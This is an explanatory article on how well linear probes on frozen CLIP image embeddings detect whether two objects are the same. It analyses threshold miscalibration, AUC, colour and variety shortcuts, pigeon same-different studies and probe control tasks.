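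This probe detects similarity between two vectors, which is weaker than sameness. If two different objects have vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the component along the constant direction is about 0.745, and the probe labels them the same. The right threshold also depends on the kind of object. If the object vectors had length 0.3 instead of 0.5, this component would be 0.857 for identical pairs and 0.921 for different pairs. A threshold of 0.76 would then label every image "different", even though the two kinds of image would still be perfectly separable.

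The average similarities that Tartaglini and colleagues measured roughly indicate how large this effect is in CLIP. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine similarity over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their average. The average ViT-B/16 embedding therefore has a length of about 0.97 for squiggles and 0.90 for photographs, so the constant part dominates much more than in the example. If all the remaining variation came from orthogonal object vectors of equal length, "same" and "different" embeddings would differ along the constant direction by about 0.02 for squiggles and 0.06 for photographs. The smaller gap for squiggles is consistent with the lower probe score on them.

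ResNet-50's average similarities are nearly the same as those of ViT-B/16, so scaling should help its probes about as much, but they did far worse. Scaling is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless ResNet-50's embeddings contain more unrelated variation that hides the gap. The probes also may not have received scaled vectors at all, although Vision Transformers have a similar step inside the network, layer normalisation, which could have the same effect earlier.

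A quadratic probe is more flexible than a linear one because it also weighs products of coordinates, so it could read the length of an additive embedding directly. In another setting, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* that quadratic probes recovered much more than linear probes about which colour went with which shape from the summary vector of a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

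### Learning to compare

Scaling would make a comparison possible by accident, but a network can also learn one. Tong and Pehlevan worked out how a small network does this in their task with pairs of symbols. Each symbol is a list of d random numbers, and the input is the two lists end to end. This input is an additive embedding with fixed positions, so a linear probe on it can't exceed 75%. Tong and Pehlevan's network has a hidden layer between its input and output, where each unit takes a weighted sum of the input and replaces any negative result with 0.

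They first built a solution by hand, with only four hidden units. Let S₁ be the sum of the numbers in the first list and S₂ the sum of those in the second. One unit computes S₁ + S₂ and another computes −S₁ − S₂. Because each replaces negative results with 0, together they give the absolute value |S₁ + S₂|. The other two units give |S₁ − S₂| in the same way. The network's output is

f = |S₁ + S₂| − ρ |S₁ − S₂|

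where ρ is a positive number, and the network answers "same" if f is above 0. For two identical symbols, the second term vanishes and f is positive. If the sums are 0.7 and 0.4 and ρ is 10, then f = 1.1 − 3 = −1.9, so the answer is "different". Two different symbols can still fool the network if their sums happen to be close. It is right about a different pair with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, about 94% for ρ = 10 and above 99% for ρ = 100.

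A linear probe cannot compute the absolute value of a difference, which is the same for 0.3 and −0.3. Four nonlinear units are enough to compute it.

Tong and Pehlevan then asked how many training symbols a network needs to find such a solution by itself. The answer depends on how much the hidden units change during training. When they change a lot, the units settle into the same pattern as in the hand-built solution: some respond to the sum of the two symbols and others to the difference. For L training symbols, the accuracy on new symbols is approximately

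½ + ½ Φ( √( 2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)) ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives about 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, whatever the value of d. The derivation simplifies the training process considerably, but simulations agreed closely with the formula.

When the hidden units barely change, training can only reweight the features that the network started with. Such a network can still succeed because "same" and "different" inputs have different statistics. For example, the sum of all the numbers in the input has twice the variance when the two symbols are identical. For an infinitely wide network of this kind, Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error is at most of the order of exp(−L/d²), where L is the number of training symbols and d is the length of the list of numbers representing each symbol. The number of symbols needed therefore grows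 at most with the square of d, so doubling d could require four times as many.

### Random features and pretrained features

A probe on a frozen CLIP embedding resembles the second kind of network, because training changes only the final weights. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about fixed features. It analyzes linear readouts from an infinitely wide network with random weights, for inputs made up of separate components. Such a readout can fit any training set, but its output on a new input is only a sum of values for the combinations of components that appeared in training. If both objects appeared in training but not as this pair, the output is one value for each object plus a constant, which is again the additive score.

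This restriction doesn't apply to Tong and Pehlevan's networks with fixed features when they have enough data. Presumably, the random lists of numbers that represent the symbols partly resemble one another, so what a network learns about some symbols carries over to others.

Neither result puts a limit on CLIP, because both start from random features. CLIP's features come from its original training, and some of them may already respond to matching objects. If one coordinate of the embedding did so reliably, a probe could learn the task from a few examples. The theory describes what to expect if CLIP's original training contributed nothing relevant. There is also no obvious value of d for two mugs in a photograph, so we can't use the d² rule to judge whether the 1,200 training objects that Tartaglini and colleagues used were few or many.

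Tong and Pehlevan ran one test with pretrained features. They passed pairs of small photographs through a frozen VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, then trained their own network on the results to decide whether the two photographs belonged to the same class, and tested it on new classes. In general, networks whose hidden units changed more during training needed fewer training classes, although the one whose units changed most did worst, possibly because it overfitted. The frozen features were therefore useful for comparison, but the task was easier than a CLIP probe's because VGG-19 processed each photograph separately and the network that compared them had a hidden layer. A linear probe on a single CLIP embedding has neither advantage, so it can succeed only if the encoder has already done the nonlinear part of the comparison.

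## What does chance accuracy on another dataset show?

Chance accuracy on another dataset shows that one particular set of weights and one threshold fail there. The embedding may still contain the information, and so may the probe's own score. A probe can score 50% on new objects for at least three reasons:

- **Missing information.** The weighted sum that separated "same" from "different" images in training doesn't depend on whether the new objects match.
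- **A misplaced threshold.** The weighted sum still ranks "same" images above "different" ones, but both kinds fall on one side of the threshold.
- **A different definition.** The new dataset counts some pairs as different that the probe's rule counts as the same, such as mirror images.

A probe can score near chance on a dataset even when the embeddings encode whether the objects in it are the same or different. The ViT-B/16 probe trained on squiggles scored 51.1% on characters, but the probe trained on characters scored 94.4%, so some direction in the embeddings does separate "same" from "different" characters. The squiggles probe either used another direction or had its threshold in the wrong place.

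### How a threshold goes wrong

A probe with its threshold at 0 might score every "same" training image +2 and every "different" one −2. On a new kind of object, it might score "same" images +5 and "different" images +3. All the new scores are above 0, so the probe would label every image "same" and its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUC would still be 1.0. Moving the threshold to 4 would raise the accuracy to 100% without changing the weights.

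Such a shift is likely whenever two datasets look different overall. If the average embedding moves from m to m′, the average score changes by w·(m′ − m), and large weights magnify this change. To get a rough idea of its size from the scaling effect in the previous section, suppose a probe used only the component along a constant direction that all the datasets shared. Given the average similarities that Tartaglini and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16, this component would be roughly 0.96 for "same" squiggles and 0.98 for "different" ones, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for photographs. With a threshold of 0.97, the probe would classify every squiggles image correctly but label every photographs image "same". The real datasets probably don't share one constant direction, so this is only an illustration.

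Probes on other models show that ranking and score level can fail separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small probes to predict from a language model's internal vectors whether its answer to a problem was correct. On competition mathematics, a probe trained on logic problems ranked answers slightly better than one trained on that mathematics (AUC 0.81 versus 0.80), but its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for the mathematics probe. On the logic problems, a probe trained on school mathematics ranked answers worse than one trained on the logic problems (AUC 0.56 versus 0.67), although its probabilities were off by only 0.10 on average.

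A new threshold can correct the first kind of failure. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on images from one generator often labelled images from unfamiliar generators as real, because the scores of the fake images had shifted. Adding a single number to a detector's scores, chosen using a small sample of the new images, substantially improved accuracy without changing the detector itself. Their justification assumes that the shift is about the same for every fake image. A new threshold can't help when the scores no longer rank the two classes correctly. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for unsafe requests on one benchmark, tested them on another, and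 found AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.67.

Nobody has published either check for the frozen CLIP probes. It would take little work to keep the weights, choose a new threshold on a few hundred labelled images from the new dataset, and measure accuracy on the rest.

### Seven scores of exactly 50.0

The ResNet-50 probe table does contain a clue. It has twelve cross-dataset scores, and seven of them are exactly 50.0%.

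Guessing would rarely produce so many scores of 50.0%. If a probe guessed independently on each of 6,400 images, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Its score would round to 50.0% only if it got between 3,197 and 3,203 answers right, which happens about 7% of the time. On average, fewer than one of the twelve scores would round to 50.0%, and the probability of seven or more doing so would be about one in 200,000 if the scores were independent.

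The test set is balanced, so a probe that gives every image the same label gets exactly 3,200 right. If ten random images get the other label, the accuracy still rounds to 50.0% about two times in three. The probes behind the seven scores therefore most likely gave nearly all the images the same label. Four of the twelve ViT-B/16 scores are also 50.0%, and with either encoder, every probe trained on another dataset scored 50.0% on squiggles.

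This is an inference from rounded accuracies, and Tartaglini and colleagues do not report it. Checking the ranking would require the raw scores or an AUC computed from them. When all the scores lie on one side of the threshold, the probe gives every image the same label, and accuracy is 50% however the scores are ordered. An exact 50.0% is therefore weaker evidence that the embeddings lack the information than 50.3% from a probe that used both labels about equally often.

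A classifier can give such one-sided answers and still rank images well, as some detectors of AI-generated images do. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing these detectors, reports one with an AUC of 0.81 that detects only 12% of the generated images, because almost all images, real and generated, score below its threshold.

### AUC after fine-tuning

Tartaglini and colleagues did publish AUCs for the CLIP encoders they fine-tuned on the task. Each cell below gives the median accuracy in percent, then the median AUC, over five training runs.

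| Encoder and fine-tuning dataset | Tested on squiggles | Tested on characters | Tested on shapes | Tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, squiggles | 99.6 / 1.00 | 97.7 / 1.00 | 99.1 / 1.00 | 96.7 / 1.00 |
| ViT-B/16, characters | 55.3 / 0.93 | 99.4 / 1.00 | 99.6 / 1.00 | 91.2 / 1.00 |
| ViT-B/16, shapes | 50.0 / 0.62 | 55.4 / 0.91 | 100 / 1.00 | 100 / 1.00 |
| ViT-B/16, photographs | 50.0 / 0.63 | 68.0 / 0.93 | 99.8 / 1.00 | 100 / 1.00 |
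| ResNet-50, squiggles | 97.7 / 0.99 | 82.9 / 0.95 | 86.9 / 0.93 | 82.0 / 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, characters | 82.1 / 0.96 | 97.4 / 0.99 | 92.8 / 0.96 | 91.8 / 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, shapes | 56.0 / 0.80 | 78.1 / 0.91 | 98.1 / 1.00 | 96.1 / 0.99 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50.1 / 0.83 | 59.3 / 0.94 | 93.4 / 0.99 | 97.3 / 0.99 |

The ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on shapes did badly on both squiggles and characters, but for different reasons. On characters, its accuracy was 55.4% and its AUC 0.91, so it ranked most images correctly but its threshold was badly placed. (Another table in the paper gives the accuracy as 56.0%.) On squiggles, its accuracy was 50.0% and its AUC only 0.62, so it had also lost most of its ability to rank the images.

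The AUC gives an estimate of how much a better threshold would help. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve, the AUC is Φ(s/√2), as *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes, where s is the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two spreads are equal, the best threshold lies midway between the averages and gives an accuracy of Φ(s/2). An AUC of 0.91 then corresponds to a best accuracy of about 83%, and an AUC of 0.62 to about 59%. By this estimate, a new threshold would recover about 28 points on characters but only 9 on squiggles.

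Accuracy near 50% doesn't show which case applies. The ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs scored 50.1% on squiggles, almost the same as the corresponding ViT-B/16, but its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.63 for the ViT. With the best threshold, the ResNet might have reached about 75% accuracy.

Tartaglini and colleagues also attribute some, but not all, of the weak transfer to a miscalibrated threshold. That share may be different for the frozen probes, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings.

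The closest published check on a frozen encoder is a footnote in an earlier conference paper, Puebla and Bowers (2021), *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* They froze pretrained ResNet-50 encoders, trained only the classifier on top, and reported results similar to those from training every layer. The models with every layer trained ranked images poorly on some new kinds of object, so the ranking itself seems to have failed there with frozen encoders too. However, the encoders had learned from labelled photographs or sketches without captions, and the classifier had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, which made it more flexible than a linear probe.

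A few labelled examples of the new kind might be enough to correct a threshold. This could matter for the convolutional networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, which scored about 95% on six of the nine object types that Puebla and Bowers added, each time after training without that type. In this method, a network adjusts its weights on 4 to 10 labelled images of one type before it classifies others of that type. If the held-out tests included this step, as the method normally requires, the networks had a chance to correct their thresholds, unlike the CLIP probes.

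### A threshold on similarity

The encoder that transferred best, the ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on squiggles, also failed on some datasets. Tartaglini and colleagues tested it on the nine datasets of Puebla and Bowers, and its AUC was at or near 1 on all except the angular lines and the arrows. They then tested it on four harder datasets from the same source. In these, two "different" objects can be rectangles or straight lines whose lengths differ by as little as 4 pixels, or pairs of connected squares or circles in mirrored arrangements.

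The encoder labelled at least 99.95% of the images in each of the four datasets "same". Its average scores for "same" did differ somewhat:

| Dataset | Average score, "same" images | Average score, "different" images |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Straight lines | 3.81 | 3.61 |
| Connected squares | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| Connected circles | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Tartaglini and colleagues propose that the model measures how similar two objects are and answers "same" when the similarity exceeds a threshold it learned from squiggles. If all the objects in a new dataset look alike, even pairs of different objects exceed that threshold. To test this, they made 1,000 images of single objects per dataset and measured the average cosine similarity between the fine-tuned encoder's embeddings of different objects. The AUC was much lower in the five datasets with the most similar objects (the four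 harder datasets and the angular lines) than in the others. The arrows were an exception, since their average similarity was in the range where the model usually did well. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble telling apart arrows that overlapped or lay close together.

The account also fits how CLIP Vision Transformers fine-tuned on the four flat datasets scored 80% to 90% on realistic images of 3D objects. Two copies of an object in these images differ in lighting and rotation, so a model that required an exact match would label them "different".

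A misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the AUC would have stayed near 1 on the harder datasets, but it was only slightly above chance on rectangles and straight lines. The comparison must also be too coarse to rank near-identical pairs reliably. Puebla and Bowers found the same with networks they had trained on all ten of their earlier datasets. For each of the four harder datasets, they calculated the threshold that best separated the two classes. Even that threshold helped little, because many "different" images scored as high as the "same" ones.

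A frozen probe that relied on the scaling effect would have a similar weakness. The fine-tuned results make it reasonable to hypothesize that the frozen probes rely on this effect, but they don't test that hypothesis.

### Mirror images

In the angular lines dataset, the two objects in a "different" image are mirror images of each other. The ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on squiggles labelled all of these images "same", and its AUC was below 0.5. These labels count as wrong only because the dataset's definition of "same" excludes reflections.

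Tartaglini and colleagues therefore made new versions of three of their own datasets in which every "different" image showed an object beside its left-right reflection. They left out the shapes, many of which are symmetrical.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, mirrored (%) | Images labelled "same", mirrored version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Characters | 97.7 | 51.6 | 98.4 |
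| Photographs | 96.7 | 51.8 | 98.2 |

Since half the images are "same", both error rates can be calculated from the last two columns. The model labelled nearly all the "same" images correctly. It also gave the label "same" to about 97% of the mirrored characters, 96% of the mirrored photographs and 46% of the mirrored squiggles.

The model classified 97.7% of the original images correctly, so it had some information about the characters despite its 51.6% accuracy on them. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that it learned a rule that ignores reflection. They suggest that pretraining could teach this by showing each image both as it is and flipped. That seems unlikely for CLIP, because Radford and colleagues altered its training images only by random cropping. Captions could have a similar effect, since few depend on which way an object faces.

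If the model ignored reflection entirely, it would have labelled nearly all the mirrored squiggles "same", but it labelled more than half of them "different". This result points to a simpler account, that mirrored objects may just be so similar to the originals that their similarity often exceeds the threshold. The AUC on the mirrored datasets would help decide between these accounts, because a model that ignored reflection would rank mirrored pairs no lower than identical ones.

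An AUC near 0.5 on another dataset can occur because the embeddings lack the relevant information or because the model's definition of "same" differs from the dataset's. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the test pairs and checking which ones the model classifies as the same.

The frozen probes' four datasets share one definition of "same", so a change of definition can't explain the probes' failures. But a probe may have learned a different rule that also gives the right answers on its training objects. If a probe trained on shapes had learned to compare colours, it would call every pair of black squiggles the same and score exactly 50.0%, as the shapes probes did.

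### From shapes to photographs

The ViT-B/16 probe trained on shapes scored 90.4% on photographs, by far the best transfer of any frozen probe. This accuracy is high enough to put a lower limit on the AUC. Let t be the share of "same" images that the probe got right and u the share of "different" images. Every "same" image it got right scores above every "different" image it got right, so the AUC is at least t × u. An accuracy of 90.4% means that t + u = 1.808. Neither share can exceed 1, so t × u, and therefore the AUC on photographs, is at least 0.808. The high accuracy also means that the probe's threshold was roughly right for photographs.

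The score is also well above 75%, the highest accuracy any linear probe can reach on additive embeddings, however its weights were chosen. A probe trained only on shapes therefore detects information in the embeddings of photographs that depends on both objects jointly. This is the best evidence that frozen CLIP embeddings contain a signal related to sameness that isn't specific to one dataset.

The reverse transfer supports much less. The photographs probe's 70.6% accuracy on shapes is below 75%, so it sets no useful lower limit on the AUC. The AUC could also be as high as 1, because a probe that ranked the images perfectly would still score 70.6% if its threshold led it to label every "same" image correctly but only about 41% of the "different" ones. The difference between 90.4% and 70.6% may therefore reflect only where the two thresholds lie.

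Transfer between these two datasets is also an easy test. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on shapes from random initial weights. It scored 82.6% on new shapes and 82.9% on photographs, but only 51.2% on squiggles. Training updated the whole network, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of a probe on frozen embeddings. But they show that a network can apply a rule learned on shapes to photographs without having a general ability to compare objects.

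We can't tell from the 90.4% accuracy what the shared signal is, because different objects in both datasets usually differ in several ways at once. If the signal tracked whole-object sameness with a suitable threshold, the shapes probe should have done better than 50.0% on squiggles and characters. A misplaced threshold could explain those two failures, but without the probe's scores on these datasets, we have no evidence that it does.

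## When does a high probe score come from a shortcut?

A high probe score comes from a shortcut when some feature other than the match between the two objects separates "same" from "different" images in both the training and test sets. Testing on new objects doesn't prevent this if the same feature separates their images too. The clearest case is the coloured shapes, where "different" objects differ in colour, texture and outline at once, so comparing colours alone would be enough to classify the images.

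Nobody appears to have published shortcut tests for the frozen CLIP probes. Tartaglini and colleagues ran several on encoders they had fine-tuned or trained from scratch, and some of those scored above 90% while relying mostly on colour and texture.

### Candidate shortcuts

At least four kinds of feature could predict the label without a comparison of the two whole objects.

- Colour or texture alone can separate the two classes of shapes, and probably most photographs, because two different real objects seldom have the same colours. It can't help with squiggles or characters, which consist of plain lines.
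- One small region may be enough. Two identical objects match everywhere, including the top left corner. If different objects nearly always differ in that corner, a model can ignore the rest.
- The overall variety of the image differs between the classes. Two different objects tend to bring more colours, textures and kinds of edge into the picture than two copies of one object, and a model could measure this without locating either object.
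- Particular objects may have their own statistics. If one mug appears mostly in "same" training images, the mug alone predicts the label.

Object statistics mainly raise accuracy on the training images. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on squiggles, its training error fell almost to zero, but it scored 49.8% on new squiggles. They took this to mean that it had memorised the training images. A probe that gives each object a value and adds the two values can't exceed 75% on a balanced test, and all four ViT-B/16 probes scored higher.

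Testing on new objects is a weaker safeguard against shortcuts if those objects share features with the training objects. The coloured shapes have only 16 outlines, so the test set almost certainly repeats outlines from the training set in new colours and textures.

### Counting colours with a weighted sum

A probe that uses a variety shortcut can score above 75%, because variety is not a sum of separate contributions from the two objects. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is 1 if the image contains any red and 0 otherwise, and other coordinates do the same for blue, green and so on. The red coordinate is then 1 whether the image contains one red object or two.

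A probe with a weight of −1 on every colour coordinate and b = 1.5 gives two red objects a score of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and labels them "same". It gives a red object and a blue one a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and labels them "different". It correctly labels every pair of single-coloured objects that either match completely or differ in colour, including objects that weren't in its training data. Images of black squiggles contain only one object colour, so it labels them all "same", which would explain why the ViT-B/16 probes trained on shapes and photographs scored 50.0% on squiggles.

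This is only an illustration, but CLIP's training makes such coordinates plausible, since captions often mention what an image contains. For line drawings, some coordinates might similarly register loops, corners or crossing strokes. Two different characters would then usually activate more of these coordinates than two copies of one character. The probe would give weight to the features that vary among characters, which may hardly vary among squiggles. Such a measure of variety could therefore be the unidentified signal that Tartaglini and colleagues suspected was behind the squiggles and characters scores, but nobody has tested this.

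### Taking away colour and texture

Tartaglini and colleagues made two more versions of the shapes dataset to find out which properties their encoders compared. The greyscale version removes colour but keeps texture. The masked version covers each object in one flat grey, so only its outline remains. They trained each encoder on one version and tested it on all three. Training changed all the encoder's weights, so the results don't directly apply to probes on frozen embeddings.

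A ViT-B/16 trained from random weights on coloured shapes scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes, but only 66.2% on greyscale shapes and 62.6% on masked ones, apparently because it had learned to compare colours. A ViT-B/16 that started from CLIP's weights scored 100%, 98.6% and 98.2% on the same three tests. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that CLIP's training weakens the bias towards colour.

A further experiment separated the three properties more directly. They built eight test sets, one for each combination of matching and mismatching colour, texture and outline, and measured how often each encoder labelled the pairs "same". Only pairs that match in all three properties really are the same. These are the percentages of "same" answers for ViT-B/16:

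| Properties that match | Random start, trained on coloured shapes | CLIP, fine-tuned on coloured shapes | CLIP, fine-tuned on masked shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outline | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Texture | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Texture and outline | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Colour | 86 | 12 | 0 |
| Colour and outline | 87 | 41 | 47 |
| Colour and texture | 96 | 89 | 2 |
| All three | 97 | 100 | 100 |

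The encoder that started from random weights followed something close to a pure colour rule. The CLIP encoder fine-tuned on coloured shapes needed more than a colour match, but it still labelled as "same" 89% of the pairs that matched in colour and texture but had different outlines. It scored perfectly on the ordinary test because that test includes only the kinds of pairs in the first and last rows of the table, not pairs like these.

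After fine-tuning on masked shapes, the encoder labelled only 2% of pairs with matching colour and texture "same". It didn't follow a pure outline rule either. Such a rule would label every pair with matching outlines "same", but the encoder did so for only 4% of the pairs that matched in outline alone.

### A conflict between the two experiments

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. All masked shapes are the same flat grey, so two "different" ones match in colour and texture and differ only in outline. An encoder that labels 89% of such pairs "same" should get only 11% of the "different" images right, for an accuracy of about 55.5%. The published figure is 98.2%. The same calculation for all six encoders trained on coloured shapes gives the following accuracies, in percent:

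| Encoder | Expected on masked shapes | Published for masked shapes | Published for greyscale photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, random start | 50.5 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 59.0 | 99.3 | 55.8 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 55.5 | 98.2 | 60.6 |
| ResNet-50, random start | 59.5 | 82.3 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.5 | 78.4 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 76.5 | 90.8 | 76.3 |

In five of the six rows, the expected accuracy is closer to the published figure for greyscale photographs, so the paper may have swapped the labels of these two test sets. A swap would also explain why a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on greyscale photographs apparently scored 71.5% on new greyscale photographs but 100% on masked shapes. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 result fits the published labels. Flat grey objects may also affect an encoder differently from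 coloured ones. But if the labels are wrong, the CLIP encoder fine-tuned on coloured shapes scored only about 61% on masked shapes, and CLIP's training reduced reliance on colour and texture much less than the paper reports.

The frozen shapes probe scored 99.9% on the ordinary test, but a colour rule, a texture rule or a comparison of whole objects could each produce that score. Running the probe on the eight existing test sets would show which of these it uses.

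### Noise squares

Tartaglini and colleagues also tried to build a dataset without shortcuts. Each object was a 64-by-64-pixel square of random noise, so it had no recognisable shape or texture. They reasoned that an encoder fine-tuned on such squares might have to compare individual pixels, and that the resulting rule should work for any objects that match pixel for pixel. These are the accuracies of CLIP encoders after fine-tuning on noise, in percent:

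| Encoder | Noise | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 95.3 | 50.3 | 65.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 61.2 | 59.3 |

They suggest that the encoders probably learned to compare a small region of each object, such as two adjacent pixels in a corner. In random noise, comparing almost any pixel is enough to tell two objects apart, because two independent random values seldom coincide. Different photographs and textured shapes also differ in most places. Squiggles are mostly white, so two different squiggles match at most positions. If lines covered 10% of each square at random, two squiggles would differ at a given pixel only 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A model that compared just that pixel would have an accuracy of 59%, or 50% if it compared a corner that the lines never reach.

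This explains the ViT-B/16 scores well, but it doesn't explain why the ResNet-50 scored only about 60% on shapes and photographs, where a local comparison should also work. A misplaced threshold could also account for some of the low scores, and the paper gives no AUCs for this experiment that would help rule that out.

In an early experiment with ImageNet encoders, Tartaglini and colleagues aligned photographs of objects with the Vision Transformer's patch grid, so two identical objects produced identical patches. They expected this to make the task easier. The two fine-tuned Vision Transformers scored at least 99.5% on new photographs with or without alignment, but the versions trained on aligned photographs transferred less well to coloured shapes (85.6% against 91.0% for ViT-B/16, and 82.4% against 96.9% for ViT-B/32, which has larger patches). Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the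 difference to the greater variability of the unaligned images. Alignment may also have made patch matching available as a shortcut.

A probe on frozen embeddings could use a local match only if the encoder had already computed one. The variety of features in an image is a more plausible shortcut, because an encoder can encode which features are present without comparing the objects.

### Pigeons and variety

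Animal research has a well-documented case of a variety rule that looks like a concept of sameness. In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe experiments from 1997 in which pigeons saw 16 computer icons, either all identical or all different, and pecked one of two buttons. After 4,800 trials, four pigeons averaged 93% correct. They also averaged 79% on displays made from 16 icons they hadn't trained on. This second score is equivalent to a probe's in-distribution accuracy on new objects.

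The pigeons then saw mixtures, such as eight copies each of two icons. They pecked the "different" button more often as the variety of the display increased, with no sharp boundary. If they had learned "all identical", they should have pecked "different" for every mixture.

The researchers measured variety by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the proportion of icons in the display that are of kind i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have 4. Entropy depends on the proportions as well as the number of kinds. If a display has four kinds of icon, its entropy is about 1 when there are 13 of one kind and one of each of the others, and 2 when there are four of each. The pigeons chose "different" more often for the even split. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, entropy accounted for 85% of the variance between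 types of mixed display, compared with 70% for the number of kinds.

If a pigeon trained on 16 icons judges displays by their entropy, it should treat two different icons as "same", because their entropy is 1, which is closer to 0 (16 identical icons) than to 4 (16 different icons). Young, Wasserman and Garner report this result in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*. They also report that accuracy on displays of different icons improved with the number of icons, while accuracy on displays of identical icons did not depend on it.

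The pigeons' rule transferred to new icons but failed when the number of icons changed. A probe trained on pairs could be tested similarly on images of three or four objects, where it should label an image "same" only if all the objects match.

When an image contains exactly two objects, telling whether they are the same is equivalent to telling whether the image contains one kind of object or two. The model is using a shortcut if it measures the variety of colours or edges instead. To detect this, researchers could make "same" images of two identical patchwork balls with six colours each, and "different" images of a plain red cup and a plain blue one. A probe that counted colours would tend to get both wrong.

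Pigeons can do more than measure variety. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that Katz and Wright trained pigeons to judge whether a photograph matched the one before it, and that the birds transferred this skill very well to new photographs. The rule an animal learns seems to depend partly on its training displays, and the same may be true of a probe.

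### When graded similarity counts as sameness

Some rules based on similarity can more reasonably be counted as a form of sameness. For example, the ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on squiggles seems to use a similarity threshold that Tartaglini and colleagues call "fuzzy". On a dataset where "different" images show a polygon beside a scrambled copy, the encoder made few errors, and most of them were cases where it classified a polygon and a slightly scrambled copy as the same.

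Judging sameness by a similarity threshold is arguably a shortcut, because sameness is all or nothing and applies to anything, including sounds and ideas, while a threshold that suits squiggles may be wrong for rectangles. Tong and Pehlevan draw on a distinction in comparative psychology between perceptual behaviour, which takes exhaustive training and is sensitive to irrelevant details, and conceptual behaviour, which takes few examples and ignores such details. They suggest that pigeons may judge sameness in a similar way to a network whose internal features barely change in training. That description also fits a probe on frozen embeddings.

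Exact identity is a poor standard for vision, because two views of one mug never match pixel for pixel. For this reason, Tartaglini and colleagues treat their encoders' success with rotated 3D objects as evidence of a more abstract relation. Tong and Pehlevan also studied a version of their task with random noise added to both symbols. Two noisy copies of one symbol are never identical, so the best possible rule has to tolerate small differences, and even an ideal observer sometimes gets it wrong. With enough training symbols, the networks whose features changed most came close to the ideal observer's accuracy on new symbols.

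Psychologists also have not settled whether graded representations can support abstract thought. Carstensen and Frank (2021) discuss the question in *Do graded representations support abstract thought?*, using "same" and "different" as a central example. Tong and Pehlevan cite them for the idea that representations may lie on a continuum between perceptual and conceptual.

Whether a similarity measure is a shortcut depends largely on which properties it compares. A measure that ignores outlines will treat a red striped star and a red striped square as the same, however strict its threshold, so it is a shortcut for any task in which outlines matter. A measure that compares colour, texture and outline but misses a difference of a few pixels is better described as having limited resolution, as human vision does. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing one property at a time in small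 steps. If the measure is not a shortcut, its similarity score should fall as the difference grows, whichever relevant property they change.

The kind of error is less informative. When the squiggles-trained encoder made an error, it nearly always labelled a "different" image "same". Tartaglini and colleagues relate this to an argument from developmental psychology that a child or an animal can pass many same-different tests by recognising sameness, without a separate concept of difference. But a similarity threshold can also produce these errors, so they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

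### Random labels for pairs of objects

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

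A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer could have memorised most of its answers.

Researchers could choose 1,000 pairs of objects, half of them identical, and randomly assign each pair a label that stays the same however the two objects are arranged. They would train one probe on the random labels and another on the real ones, using some arrangements of each pair for training and others for testing. If the probe scored 95% on the random labels, a score of 99% on the real labels would be weak evidence that the embedding represents sameness.

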